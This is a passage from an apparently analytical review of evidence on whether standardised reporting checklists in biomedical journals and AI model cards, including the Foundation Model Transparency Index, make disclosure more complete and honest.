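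Improving the form seems to achieve less than checking it. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, thought that authors might struggle to combine CONSORT with its special versions, so they built a website that produced a single checklist tailored to each trial. Authors revising manuscripts for 46 journals used the site, which randomly gave them either the tailored checklist or only a tool for drawing the patient diagram.

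The tailored checklist made no important difference, though the result is less precise than the researchers had hoped. They had to exclude 127 of the 324 manuscripts, mainly because these did not report randomised trials. The tailoring also depended on authors choosing the right special versions of the checklist, and for more than a fifth of the remaining manuscripts they chose the wrong one or missed one they needed.

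Asking peer reviewers to check manuscripts did not make reporting more complete either. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (2023) covers two randomised trials with 421 manuscripts. In one, several journals, including The BMJ and PLOS ONE, emailed reviewers a list of the ten most important and poorly reported CONSORT items and asked them to request any that were missing.

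| Trial | What one group had and the other did not | Who checked the paper against the list | Share of items reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues | A request for an ARRIVE checklist | Nobody | 39.5%, against 36.8% without |
| Hopewell and colleagues | A tailored CONSORT checklist | Nobody in particular | 51%, against 47% without |
| *Reminding Peer Reviewers* | An email to reviewers listing important items | Peer reviewers, if they acted on the email | No improvement |
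| Blanco and colleagues | Specific requests from a specialist | The specialist | 88%, against 71% without |

The percentages are not comparable from one row to the next, because each team scored different items.

An earlier trial also suggests that expertise is important. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2007) found that papers improved when a journal added a methodological expert to the reviewers, but not significantly when it gave reviewers a checklist. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) combined the checklist result with one from another study at the same Spanish journal, covering 152 manuscripts in total. It also found no effect from checklists, but its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit.

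One exception to this pattern is a randomised trial, mentioned by Blanco and colleagues, in which a writing tool based on CONSORT moderately improved reporting without an editor's checks. Authors use such a tool while writing, when adding a missing fact takes little effort. A form may therefore work better if authors use it as they write than if they complete it afterwards.

### The mandatory checklist at Nature

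The most encouraging results come from Nature and its sister journals, although nobody randomised the manuscripts. From May 2013, these journals required researchers to complete a checklist when revising life sciences manuscripts. Researchers had to state whether they had used randomisation, blinding and a sample size calculation, whether they had excluded any data, and where the manuscript addressed each point.

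*Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (NPQIP Collaborative Group, 2019) compared animal studies submitted to these journals before and after the change. Before it, none of 203 papers covered all of the four items relevant to them. Afterwards, 31 of 189 (16.4%) did. (The abstract gives the total as 181, but 189 matches the percentage.) Among papers on similar subjects from other publishers, 1 of 164 did so before the change and 1 of 189 after.

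The rise from zero to 16.4% understates the change, because a paper had to cover every relevant item to count. By the end, 68% of the papers in the Nature journals dealt with randomisation in some way, 63% with blinding and 64% with sample size calculations. In the other journals, the figures were 12%, 5% and 3%.

To get credit, authors only had to say whether they had taken a precaution, and most did so by saying that they had not.

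| Precaution | Papers that reported using it, before and after | Papers that mentioned it in another way, usually to say they had not used it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation (with the method) | 2%, then 11% | 8%, then 57% |
| Blinding | 4%, then 23% | 2%, then 40% |
| Sample size calculation | 2%, then 15% | 2%, then 49% |

The comparison journals were a weak match for Nature because they included nearly 200 titles, few of them as selective, and their standards may have been changing in different ways. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* (Han, Olonisakin and colleagues, 2017) used Cell, which was a closer match. Cell is about as prestigious as Nature and recommended that authors report much the same information, but did not require a checklist.

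The researchers took 20 animal studies each from Nature and Cell in early 2013, and another 20 from each in early 2015. The number that said whether the animals had been randomised rose from 3 to 17 at Nature and fell from 1 to 0 at Cell. The number that reported on blinding rose from 7 to 20 at Nature and from 1 to 6 at Cell. The samples are small, but the differences for randomisation are too large to be due to chance.

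In 2016, Cell adopted a stricter form of its own, a structured methods section with a standard table of materials. Menke, Roelandse and colleagues (2020), in *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric*, used software to search more than a million papers for details such as which antibodies the researchers had used. Antibodies are common laboratory materials, and readers often cannot tell which product a paper means. From 2014 to 2019, the share of antibodies that readers could identify rose from 11.1% to 96.7% at Cell, but only from 22.7% to 32.2% at PLOS ONE.

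This is a large improvement, but an antibody's catalogue number is easy to look up, and reporting it embarrasses nobody. Even so, the form may not have been enough without an editor's involvement. Menke and colleagues note that authors did not routinely supply standard codes for their materials in response to a journal's instructions or checklist, but that a direct request from an editor was highly effective.

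### Reviews of journals that endorse CONSORT

Researchers have studied CONSORT far more than any other checklist, but mostly with weaker methods. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, combined 50 studies of 16,604 medical trials. They compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not, using 27 measures of how completely they reported trials. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the measures, and five of those differences were significant. For example, their papers were 81% more likely to explain adequately how researchers kept upcoming treatment assignments secret.

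None of the 50 studies was randomised, so the result could easily be misleading for the same reason as the gap in the invented example of 100 model releases. Journals with careful editors may be more likely to endorse CONSORT, and they would publish better reports even without it. Three of the review's five authors also led the group that developed CONSORT.

However, the review could underestimate what an enforced checklist would do. A journal only had to recommend CONSORT in its instructions to authors to count as endorsing it, and Turner and colleagues could not find out which journals checked compliance. The evidence for other guidelines is less favourable. According to *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* (2024), a review of nine guidelines could not establish whether endorsement goes with more complete papers.

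### Why Nature's results were so much better than PLOS ONE's

Both research teams gave credit to authors who said they had not randomised their animals. The share of papers with such a statement rose from 10% to 68% at the Nature journals, while at PLOS ONE it was 42% with the checklist and 29% without.

Part of the rise at Nature may have had other causes. The NPQIP group thinks the journals' editors and peer reviewers probably began to pay more attention to reporting when the checklist arrived, and comparing papers from before and after cannot separate the effect of that attention from the effect of the form. The trial at PLOS ONE could separate the two, because the same editors handled both groups of manuscripts at the same time.

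The two checklists also differed in length and timing. Nature's had about ten items, while ARRIVE has 38, and Hair and colleagues suspect that shorter lists work better. Nature's authors completed theirs during revision, when they were close to a publication that could make their careers, whereas PLOS ONE's did so on submission. But neither a short list nor asking during revision seems to be enough on its own. The email to peer reviewers listed only ten items and did not improve reporting, and authors in Hopewell's trial received their checklist during revision.

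Checking is the best-supported explanation for the difference in results. Nature's editors were heavily involved, whereas PLOS ONE's staff never looked at the content of the checklists, and in Blanco's trial only the checking differed between the groups. Who does the checking also seems to matter. A specialist who writes "say who was blinded" gives the author a specific task, while a peer reviewer given a list of ten items may never open it. This explanation still rests heavily on one trial with 24 manuscripts.

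Nature's editors did not fully enforce their checklist either. About a third of the later papers still gave no information on randomisation, and slightly more gave none on blinding or sample size calculations. The NPQIP group did not see the completed checklists, so it could not tell whether authors had left those items blank or claimed to cover them.

### Reporting a precaution and taking it

Reporting can improve even if the experiments do not. Suppose that 20 of 100 laboratories blind their measurements, but only four mention it. If a journal then makes every laboratory say truthfully whether it blinded, the share of papers that report blinding rises from 4% to 20%, although no laboratory has changed what it does. The real rise at the Nature journals, from 4% to 23%, could have happened in much the same way.

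Authors completed Nature's checklist during revision, when most of their experiments were over and it was too late to randomise animals they had already treated. The checklist was available online, so some later authors may have planned their experiments with it in mind, but neither study of the journal measured this.

Some authors may also have claimed precautions that they did not take. Han and colleagues consider this possibility and point out that many authors admitted not taking precautions. Of the papers that dealt with each precaution, 47% said that the researchers had not randomised, 55% that they had not blinded and 40% that they had not calculated a sample size. These admissions are good evidence that many authors were honest, but they cannot show that the others were, and nobody compared the papers with laboratory records.

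When researchers admit that nobody blinded the measurements, readers know to trust the result less and don't have to guess whether anyone did. Such admissions are also evidence against the view that forms are only a ritual. The equivalent for AI would be a developer writing "No outside group tested this model" where it had previously written nothing.

### What carries over to AI companies

The disappointing result at PLOS ONE is probably the one that applies best to AI developers. Researchers wanted the journal to publish their work, and its staff had told them that the checklist was compulsory. Nearly all of them returned it, but their papers hardly improved. A company that fills in a voluntary template has even less reason to disclose anything awkward. One difference favours the company, since journalists and rivals read a leading developer's model card, while few people study the checklist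 behind an ordinary biology paper.

The success of Nature's checklist is less likely to carry over to model cards, because it depended on editors who could refuse to publish a paper. An AI company publishes its own model card, and nobody can send it back for revision. A regulator or a major customer might be able to play the editor's role, but only if the company needed its approval.

Admitting a shortcoming also cannot have hurt researchers much at Nature, because the journal accepted papers whose authors said they had not blinded their measurements. An AI developer that admits it never tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon might lose customers or attract an investigation. Getting honest answers from developers would require treating a blank at least as severely as an admission, as editors do when they send back incomplete forms.

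Most of the biologists saw their checklist after finishing their experiments, when they could change only how they described the work. An AI developer that knows the form before it starts testing can still run a missing test or record which safeguards were on. The journal trials may therefore underestimate what a form could do for AI safety, and they provide almost no evidence on whether it would change the tests themselves.

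Blanco spent an average of 87 minutes checking each manuscript, or about 11 minutes per item. At that pace, checking a report against the 28 criteria of STREAM, the standard for reporting chemistry and biology tests, would take about five hours per test. A report with 20 such tests would take around 100 hours of a specialist's time, which a large company or a government institute could easily provide.

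But a check like Blanco's only establishes whether the information is in the document. A specialist checking an AI developer's completed template would notice if it said "external testing: see page 40" and page 40 did not name the testers. They could not tell whether a reported refusal rate was true, because they would be comparing one of the company's documents with another.

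## What public model and dataset cards show

The hosting site Hugging Face offers every developer the same model card template but does not reject incomplete cards, so developers can leave out the sections on bias, risks and limitations. The site's cards are direct evidence of what developers disclose on a shared, voluntary form, although most of these developers are far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

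### What developers fill in

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large survey of model cards. Their data are from October 2022, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. Fewer than half of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. They searched 32,111 cards for keywords that indicate each standard section.

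| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers explained how they had trained a model much more often than they discussed its limitations. One reason may be that limitations are harder to write about. In Hugging Face's own study of its users, participants found the sections on limitations and uses the hardest to write. The gap also grew over time, as the share of cards with a training section rose and the shares with limitations and evaluation sections fell.

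Many limitations sections contained little about the model's flaws. Only 30.1% discussed problems with the data, and 27.2% discussed problems with the model. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of these sections included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was "not intended for production", compared with 11.6% across the site, but they discussed actual flaws about as often as the sections on other cards. Evaluation sections tended to give one score for a whole test, without the breakdown by group that was central to the original model card.

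*RiskRAG* (Pooja S. B., 2025) reports that only 14% of model cards mention risks, and that 96% of those copy the text from a small set of cards. This means that fewer than six in 1,000 cards contain original text about risks.

Some of this copying is reasonable. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) point out in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* that many models on the site are variants of another developer's model, and that their cards often extend the original's. A compressed version of a model probably has similar risks to the original. But someone who retrains a model may weaken its safeguards, and a copied card would then be wrong.

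Despite a shared template, the cards use different headings. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 section names in 100 cards. Information about how to use the model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under eight. This undermines one step in the argument for standard forms, which is that a blank field makes an omission easy to see. A reader who finds no "Limitations" heading has to search the rest of the card before concluding that the developer left them out.

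Over 90% of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture, the measures of its performance and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation, about 60% covered bias and only about 20% covered interpretability, which is how well people can understand the way the model reaches its answers. Mamirov and colleagues found that cards frequently mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations but rarely described them in depth. Their summary slightly overstates the problem when it puts coverage of safety-critical topics "often" below 50%, because interpretability is the only topic that low among those for which they give figures.

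In the most recent survey, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models in January 2026. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor how people use it. Of the 500 models, 498 (99.6%) had a card and 376 (75.2%) had fields specifically about safety.

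However, Chae and colleagues found that developers frequently filled these fields with general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content". The developers did not explain how they had tested the model, what failures they had seen or what kinds of trickery had weakened its safeguards. They also usually did not disclose in any standard way whether they had trained the model on another model's answers, which can pass on that model's habits of refusing or complying.

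The four surveys give very different impressions of how many cards deal with safety.

| Survey | Cards | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooja S. B. | A collection of about 450,000 | Any mention of risks | 14% |
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111, from 2022 | A section on limitations | 17.4% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100, of varied types and sizes | Any information on safety evaluation | About 65% |
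| Chae and colleagues | The 500 most downloaded open-weight models, from 2026 | Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |

The figures of 17% for 2022 and 75% for 2026 are not comparable measures of safety disclosure. The larger surveys include many obscure models, whereas Chae and colleagues looked only at the most successful ones. A limitations section is also different from a safety field, and neither has to contain a test result.

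### The developer or the model's popularity

Chae and colleagues also tried to find out which models have the most safety information. They counted words from a list based on a US government guide to AI risks, and found that the count depended mostly on who made the model. Cards from Meta and Google used many of the words, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, used few. When the researchers used software to group cards with similar text, several groups also corresponded to particular developers.

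This is what one would expect if disclosure depended mainly on a developer's habits, since all of these companies had access to the same template. But counting words is a crude way to measure disclosure. A mention of biological weapons counts the same whether the developer ran a careful test or merely forbade people to make them. The count also misses what developers publish elsewhere, such as Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen, which neither the cards nor the licences mention.

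The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the word count, so widely used models were almost no better documented on this measure than others.

A much larger study, *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict this. It analysed 123,013 model cards and 6,481 dataset cards from August 2025, all for models or datasets with an associated research paper. A language model sorted each model card's text into eight fields, such as training data, safety considerations and ethical considerations. A missing field scored 0, and a completed one scored between 0.25 and 1, depending on the language model's confidence in the information. A card's completeness was its average score across the fields.

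More popular models tended to have more complete cards. Completeness had a correlation of 0.408 with the number of "likes" a model had received and 0.285 with its downloads. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the cards by completeness and by popularity gave the same order, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated. Downloads account for roughly 8% of the variation in the completeness rankings (0.285 squared). This relationship is weak, but clearly stronger than the one Chae and colleagues found.

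The results may differ because the two teams looked at different ranges of popularity. For example, hobbyists' experiments might get few downloads and have almost empty cards, while every model with over 100,000 downloads might come from a company that writes a reasonable card. Popular models would then have better cards across the whole site, but a survey of the top 500 would show no relationship between popularity and card quality, because every model in it would be above that threshold.

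But this is probably not the whole explanation. In 2022, Liang and colleagues found that even very popular models differed. Of the top 100, 39% had a limitations section, compared with 22.1% of the top 1,000.

The two teams also measured different things. In Zhang, Sattari and colleagues' data, the fields for safety and ethical considerations contributed almost nothing to model cards' completeness scores. Both findings could therefore be right. Popular models may have much more complete cards than obscure ones because their technical documentation is better, without disclosing any more about safety.

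Another weakness of the completeness score is that it gives full marks to a field judged "not applicable". A chatbot whose card dismissed safety as "not applicable" could therefore outscore one whose card gave a vague but honest answer.

Dataset cards were considerably more complete than model cards, but again mainly because of technical information. They contained much less about privacy, legal and ethical matters, and limitations. Datasets with more downloads tended to have somewhat more complete cards (a correlation of 0.257). This agrees with an earlier survey of the site's dataset cards by Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), which Zhang, Sattari and colleagues cite. Datasets labelled by crowdworkers tended to have less complete cards (a correlation of −0.384), even though their readers have particular reason to ask who the labellers were.

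Neither survey can show why popularity and completeness go together. Well-staffed companies may make both better models and better cards, or a good card may attract users. Liang and colleagues tested the second possibility by adding cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote the cards, which averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each. The team tracked downloads for three weeks before and after adding the cards, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards it did not change. Downloads of the 42 models rose moderately relative to the other 92.

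So developers have a commercial reason to write a card. The experiment does not show that they have a reason to disclose risks, because the researchers did not compare cards that discussed risks with cards that did not. It also cannot show whether a template makes developers more forthcoming, since the developers did not write the cards.

### Experiments on readers and writers

A few researchers have tested the forms directly. In the dissertation *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave engineers unfamiliar training data for a face-recognition problem and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Some also received a datasheet. According to a course presentation by Mishra (2021), 23 engineers took part, and all but one of those who received the datasheet opened it.

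Engineers with the datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than those without it, and relied on it heavily when working out what a problem involved. This is encouraging direct evidence that a completed datasheet can help the people who use a dataset. But the engineers without a datasheet lacked both its information and its format. To isolate the effect of the format, Boyd would have had to give them the same facts in ordinary prose.

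Filling in a datasheet may be less instructive than reading one. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* describes interviews with 14 practitioners at a large technology company who answered questions from Gebru and colleagues' datasheet. They did not connect the questions with the ethical issues behind them. Someone who does not see why a form includes a question about consent can easily give an accurate but useless answer. The practitioners also wanted documentation to fit into their existing tools and to be automatic wherever possible, which is nearly the opposite of what the datasheet's designers intended.

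*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation (2022)* proposes DocML, a tool that partly meets these wishes by helping data scientists write important sections of a model card in the same computational notebook where they develop the model. Similarly, the CONSORT-based writing tool that improved papers without an editor's checks helped authors as they wrote.

The clearest evidence that structure changes what people write comes from researchers' statements about how they used AI in their work. Many scientific publishers require these statements, but they are rare and usually vague. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) presents a form that turns researchers' answers about their use of AI into a statement. In the study, 31 academics wrote one statement without the form and another with it.

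The statements written with the form were on average roughly 20 words (127 characters) longer and met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness. The same people wrote both kinds, so differences in diligence or honesty between authors cannot explain the improvement, as they could on Hugging Face. They felt no less comfortable with the more detailed statements, even though admitting to using AI can make authors look less competent.

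The software composed the statements, so part of the extra length may just be its standard wording. The team also designed the form and the tool's requirements, and could not check whether the authors' answers were true. The result applies to AI developers only by analogy, because an academic who used a chatbot to polish a paragraph has much less to hide than a company with a dangerous model.

RiskRAG, the tool that Pooja S. B. describes, fills in the risks for the developer. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and a language model writes a text from them. The collection includes 450,000 model cards and 600 real incidents involving AI. The resulting report gives example uses of the model, the risks of each use and ways to reduce them.

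In a first study, 50 developers preferred these reports to standard model cards. In a second, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals used them to choose a model for a particular application, and the reports encouraged more careful decisions. This suggests that specific risks are more useful to readers than a general disclaimer. But Pooja S. B. tested how people responded to the reports, not whether the risks were real. A list of what has gone wrong with similar models is a good reminder of what to test, but readers can't learn from it whether the developer tested for any of those problems.

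### Cards written by language models

Several teams have now automated the writing of entire cards. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the research paper, code repository and Hugging Face page for each of 2,541 models and datasets. One language model picked out the passages relevant to each field of the card, and three small models each wrote a draft. A larger model then checked the drafts against the sources and merged them into a reference card.

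The researchers next had ten language models write each card using only the paper. They measured how many of the reference card's completed fields each model also completed, and had other language models rate the quality of a sample of the results. The model card figures for three of the ten show little relation between the two measures.

| Language model | Share of fields completed | Quality, out of 5 |
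|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 79% | 4.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 73% | 3.94 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 22% | 4.28 |

GPT-5 Mini completed fewer than a third as many fields as Gemma, but its entries were better, so ranking the cards by completeness would have put the two in the wrong order.

The language models did worst on abstract subjects such as ethical considerations, completing fewer than half the fields on average. Newer models would probably do better overall, but they would still have trouble with these subjects because many papers contain little information about them. Although a language model can find a fact in an appendix, it can't report the result of a test that nobody ran. Zhang, Li and colleagues advise people to treat the generated cards as preliminary drafts.

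Toma and colleagues tested two simpler tools on 48 popular models with long, detailed cards. The first uses a language model to rearrange an existing card to fit Mitchell and colleagues' template. It kept a median of 93.8% of the information and put nearly all of it in the right place. Although the language model was told to add nothing, the researchers found invented or misinterpreted content in 147 of 1,440 sections (10.2%).

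These errors were most common in the sections on intended users and ethical considerations, which each had problems in 15 of the 48 cards. In ten cards, the tool copied the template's description of what belongs in the ethical considerations section as if it were information about the model. In the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, it added broad claims about safety practices that were not in the original. Toma and colleagues regard such additions as vague and low-risk, but they are among the worst errors for safety disclosure because a reader could think the developer had taken precautions that it never claimed to take.

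The second tool writes a new card from a model's files and any associated paper, with a citation for each piece of information. A jury of language models then checked whether the cited files supported each section. It found support for every section in 26 of the 48 cards (54%), and the rest had an average of 1.4 unsupported sections out of about 34. Nobody checked the jury's reported errors by hand, and a section that repeated a false claim from a developer's paper would have counted as supported.

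Language models can rate automatically generated cards more highly than people do. When Zhang, Sattari and colleagues tested their own card generator, language models gave its dataset cards higher ratings than cards prepared by human annotators. Both groups of human raters preferred the annotators' cards, in one group by 3.70 to 2.74 out of 5.

Their generator also has a feature that could seriously mislead readers of a safety disclosure. If it cannot find the information for a field, it writes an answer based on the cards of similar models. It is supposed to do this only for subjects that similar models are likely to share, and the researchers include intended use, limitations and ethical considerations among these. In their own example, it filled in a coding model's licence this way, although two very similar models can easily have different licences. The example marks the borrowed entries,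 but a developer could remove the marks before publishing the card.

Some automatically generated entries are good. Liang and colleagues found that software had generated about 85% of the environmental impact sections in 2022. The same software had trained the models and could track their carbon emissions, so it had the relevant data.

Automation makes a complete card much weaker evidence of a careful developer. Writing a detailed card took Liang's colleague 40 minutes, while Zhang, Li and colleagues report that generating one with their best model costs about 15 cents. Suppose that half of all developers test their models carefully, and that when developers write cards by hand, 90% of the careful ones complete the limitations section but only 10% of the others do. A reader who sees a completed section can then be 90% confident that the developer was careful. If software leads the others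 to complete it 90% of the time too, that confidence should fall to 50%, the same as before reading the card.

Toma and colleagues told their second tool to mark gaps instead of guessing, much as Arda and colleagues did with the Croissant fields. It wrote "Insufficient information" under ethical considerations in 15 of the 48 cards. When they withheld the papers for the 26 models that had one, that section was empty in 18 of those models' cards. But a developer embarrassed by such blanks can use a tool that fills them in.

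## What leading AI developers disclose, and what goes with better disclosure

Findings about the model cards on Hugging Face may not apply to leading AI developers, because these companies have lawyers and safety teams, and journalists read what they publish. The closest thing to an experiment on them is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the scorecard of 100 yes-or-no indicators on which xAI did badly. Its researchers looked up the answers themselves in 2023, then asked companies to fill in a standard report in 2024.

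### Before and after a standard report

For the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, researchers searched for public information on ten companies and scored them on 100 indicators. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. About six months later, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 companies on the same indicators. This time each company submitted a report that addressed the indicators one by one, and the average was 58.

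Companies could include facts in their reports that they had never published before, and on average they did so for 16.6 indicators. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise to these new disclosures. If each of those indicators earned a point, the average score would have been only about 41 without them, which is consistent with that explanation.

Some of the new facts were easy to give. Several companies stated that they did not use human workers to create training data, which they might well have said in 2023 if asked. Other facts were more substantial, such as how much computing power a company used to train its model. Companies also explained how they enforce their rules for users, which is relevant to safety, but safety tests were not among the main areas of new disclosure.

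This is direct evidence that leading developers disclose more when someone gives them a list of specific questions. It is harder to tell whether the form itself mattered, because the researchers also spent several months discussing disclosure with staff at many of the companies, and the companies had seen the first ranking and knew another was coming. No comparison group got the same questions and attention without a form. As in Blanco's trial at BMJ Open, persistent requests from a specialist may explain much of the improvement.

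The set of companies also changed, which makes the rise look larger than it was for the biggest developers. Five of them appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| *Average* | *38* | *50* | *38* |

Their average rose by about 12 points in 2024, not 21, and Amazon accounts for half of that rise. OpenAI gained one point, although it also published some new information. The companies that had disclosed the least tended to gain the most, partly because they had more points left to gain. This pattern also fits the idea that a form mainly gets companies to disclose facts they have no strong reason to withhold.

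### Why the average fell in 2025

The third and latest edition came out in December 2025. The average score fell 17 points to 41. That drop is poor evidence that transparency is declining, though Stanford's institute for human-centred AI announced the result under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

One reason is that the indicators changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made the rest by modifying, splitting or merging older ones. Many of the new rules were stricter, so a company could disclose as much as before and still lose points.

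Another reason is that the researchers added four low-scoring companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. The average score of the nine companies in both editions fell by only about six points, from roughly 55 to 49. Seven of the nine scored lower, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells language models to businesses, rose from 56 to 72.

Specific facts that developers stopped disclosing are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024, but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Two of these omissions concern safety. Meta listed the kinds of behaviour it prohibited in Llama 2, but published no similar list for Llama 4. OpenAI explained in its GPT-4 system card how software and human reviewers catch people who break its rules, and how it warns,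 suspends or bans them. Its o3 system card has much less on the subject.

Both companies stopped disclosing these things while they were still filling in the Index's report, so taking part did not prevent the losses. Wan and colleagues link the losses to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market.

The form had become more standardised by then. For the first time, the researchers gave companies an example answer for each indicator. The companies' answers were longer, more alike and more likely to address the specific facts needed to score a point. IBM copied the format of almost every example. For the question on risk tests, it listed seven scores, such as 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information (higher is safer), instead of referring readers to a technical report. Wan and colleagues do not measure how much more specific the answers became, and they changed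 the questions at the same time. But the examples plausibly helped, since IBM followed them so closely.

Companies also became more explicit about what they would not disclose. Amazon acknowledged that it did not publish the information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. Anthropic replied that the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. Google sometimes gave more specific reasons. It argued, for example, that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods, and that details of its training data could help people tamper with that data.

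An explicit refusal is more informative than silence, because readers know that the company considered the question and decided not to answer. If the argument for standard forms is right, companies should also hurry to fill visible gaps, because readers will treat them as bad news. But three of the most closely watched AI companies each left about 30 gaps in a public ranking. Embarrassment was evidently not enough to make them disclose information they considered commercially valuable.

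Stanford CRFM reports that 30% of the companies it contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company replied that it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another that its team was too busy. The researchers compiled reports for six companies that had not submitted one, including Anthropic and xAI, but ten others received no score. A voluntary form can therefore miss some of the companies whose disclosures matter most, and those that take part may be unusually willing to disclose.

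### Which companies disclosed more

Four traits were associated with higher scores in 2025. The table uses the company scores published by Wan and colleagues, and its last column covers only the ten indicators on risks and mitigations.

| Trait | Average score with the trait, and without | Gap if IBM is left out | Safety points out of 10 with the trait, and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells mainly to businesses | 68, 29 | 30 | 6.0, 2.3 |
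| Wrote its own report for the Index | 54, 25 | 22 | 5.0, 1.7 |
| Lets anyone download its main model | 50, 35 | 4 | 3.6, 3.4 |
| Signed the EU's code of practice, at least in part | 45, 34 | 4 | 4.5, 1.8 |

There are only 13 companies, and one of them, IBM, has all four traits and scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history. Without IBM, the gaps for open models and for the EU code nearly disappear.

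The second row is the most relevant to standard forms. One reason for the gap is that companies writing their own reports could include facts the researchers would never have found. This mattered most for what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, where 59% of the indicators earned points only from companies that had written their own reports. The figure was 17% for the group of indicators that includes safety tests. Asking companies to complete a report therefore seems to have revealed much more about how they build models than about how they test them.

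Another reason companies that wrote their own reports scored higher is that they were more open to begin with. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as a company's terms of use or a downloadable model. A company cannot earn these points through its report, because the researchers could have found the item anyway. Companies that wrote their own reports still averaged 4.6 of the six, compared with 3.5 for the rest, so some of the gap in total scores would probably have existed without the reports.

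The results do not clearly show whether companies score higher when they write their own reports. Two companies, Anthropic and Mistral, wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic's score fell by five points and Mistral's by 37, but Mistral had also switched its main model from one that anyone could download to one it kept private. Meta wrote its own report in both years, and its score fell by 29.

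Wan and colleagues suggest that a company building a model into its own product takes on the model's risks, and so wants to know about its data, tests and safeguards. If they are right, demand from buyers matters more than the format. However, one company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for developers that sell to businesses. Amazon is also in this group and scored only 39, so having business customers does not guarantee openness.

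Developers of open models score about the same on the safety points as other developers. Without IBM, they average 2.3 out of ten, slightly below the rest. A company can let people download a model while disclosing little about its risks. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta together earned three of the 30 safety points available to them.

By contrast, signatories of the EU code disclosed considerably more about safety than non-signatories, even with IBM excluded (3.9 against 1.8). But the code came out partway through the scoring, and Wan and colleagues do not think it affected the results. More likely, companies that already disclosed more about safety were more willing to sign it.

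Total scores are a poor guide to safety disclosure. Writer scored 72 overall but only four out of ten on risks and mitigations, while OpenAI scored 35 overall but seven out of ten on risks and mitigations. Anthropic also scored seven on risks and mitigations.

### Safety tests that outsiders cannot repeat

Companies were much more willing to list risks and safeguards than to publish evidence about them.

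| What the company published in 2025 | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| A list of the safeguards it added when training the model | 8 |
| The names of outsiders it hired to test risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
| Results showing how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| The code and prompts for its risk tests | 1 |
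| The code and prompts for its tests of safeguards | 0 |

Wan and colleagues attribute the difference between the first and fifth rows to companies' incentives. A high score on an ability test helps to sell a model, while a bad result on a risk test may help somebody sue. Even the most widely published results were hard to interpret, because no company published how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its ability tests, and a model may do well partly because the questions were in its training data.

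A form made up only of lists would leave out most of this. Nine companies could fill in a field for "risks considered", but only four had published results at release.

The AI Agent Index shows something similar for agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as browsing the web or writing software. It has 45 fields for each of 30 agents, and only 198 of the 1,350 fields (15%) have no public information. Despite this apparent completeness, only four of the agents have their own system card. A card for the underlying model is not a full substitute, because an agent with access to someone's email or bank account can do damage that the model could not do in a chat window.

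### A long system card with a reassuring headline

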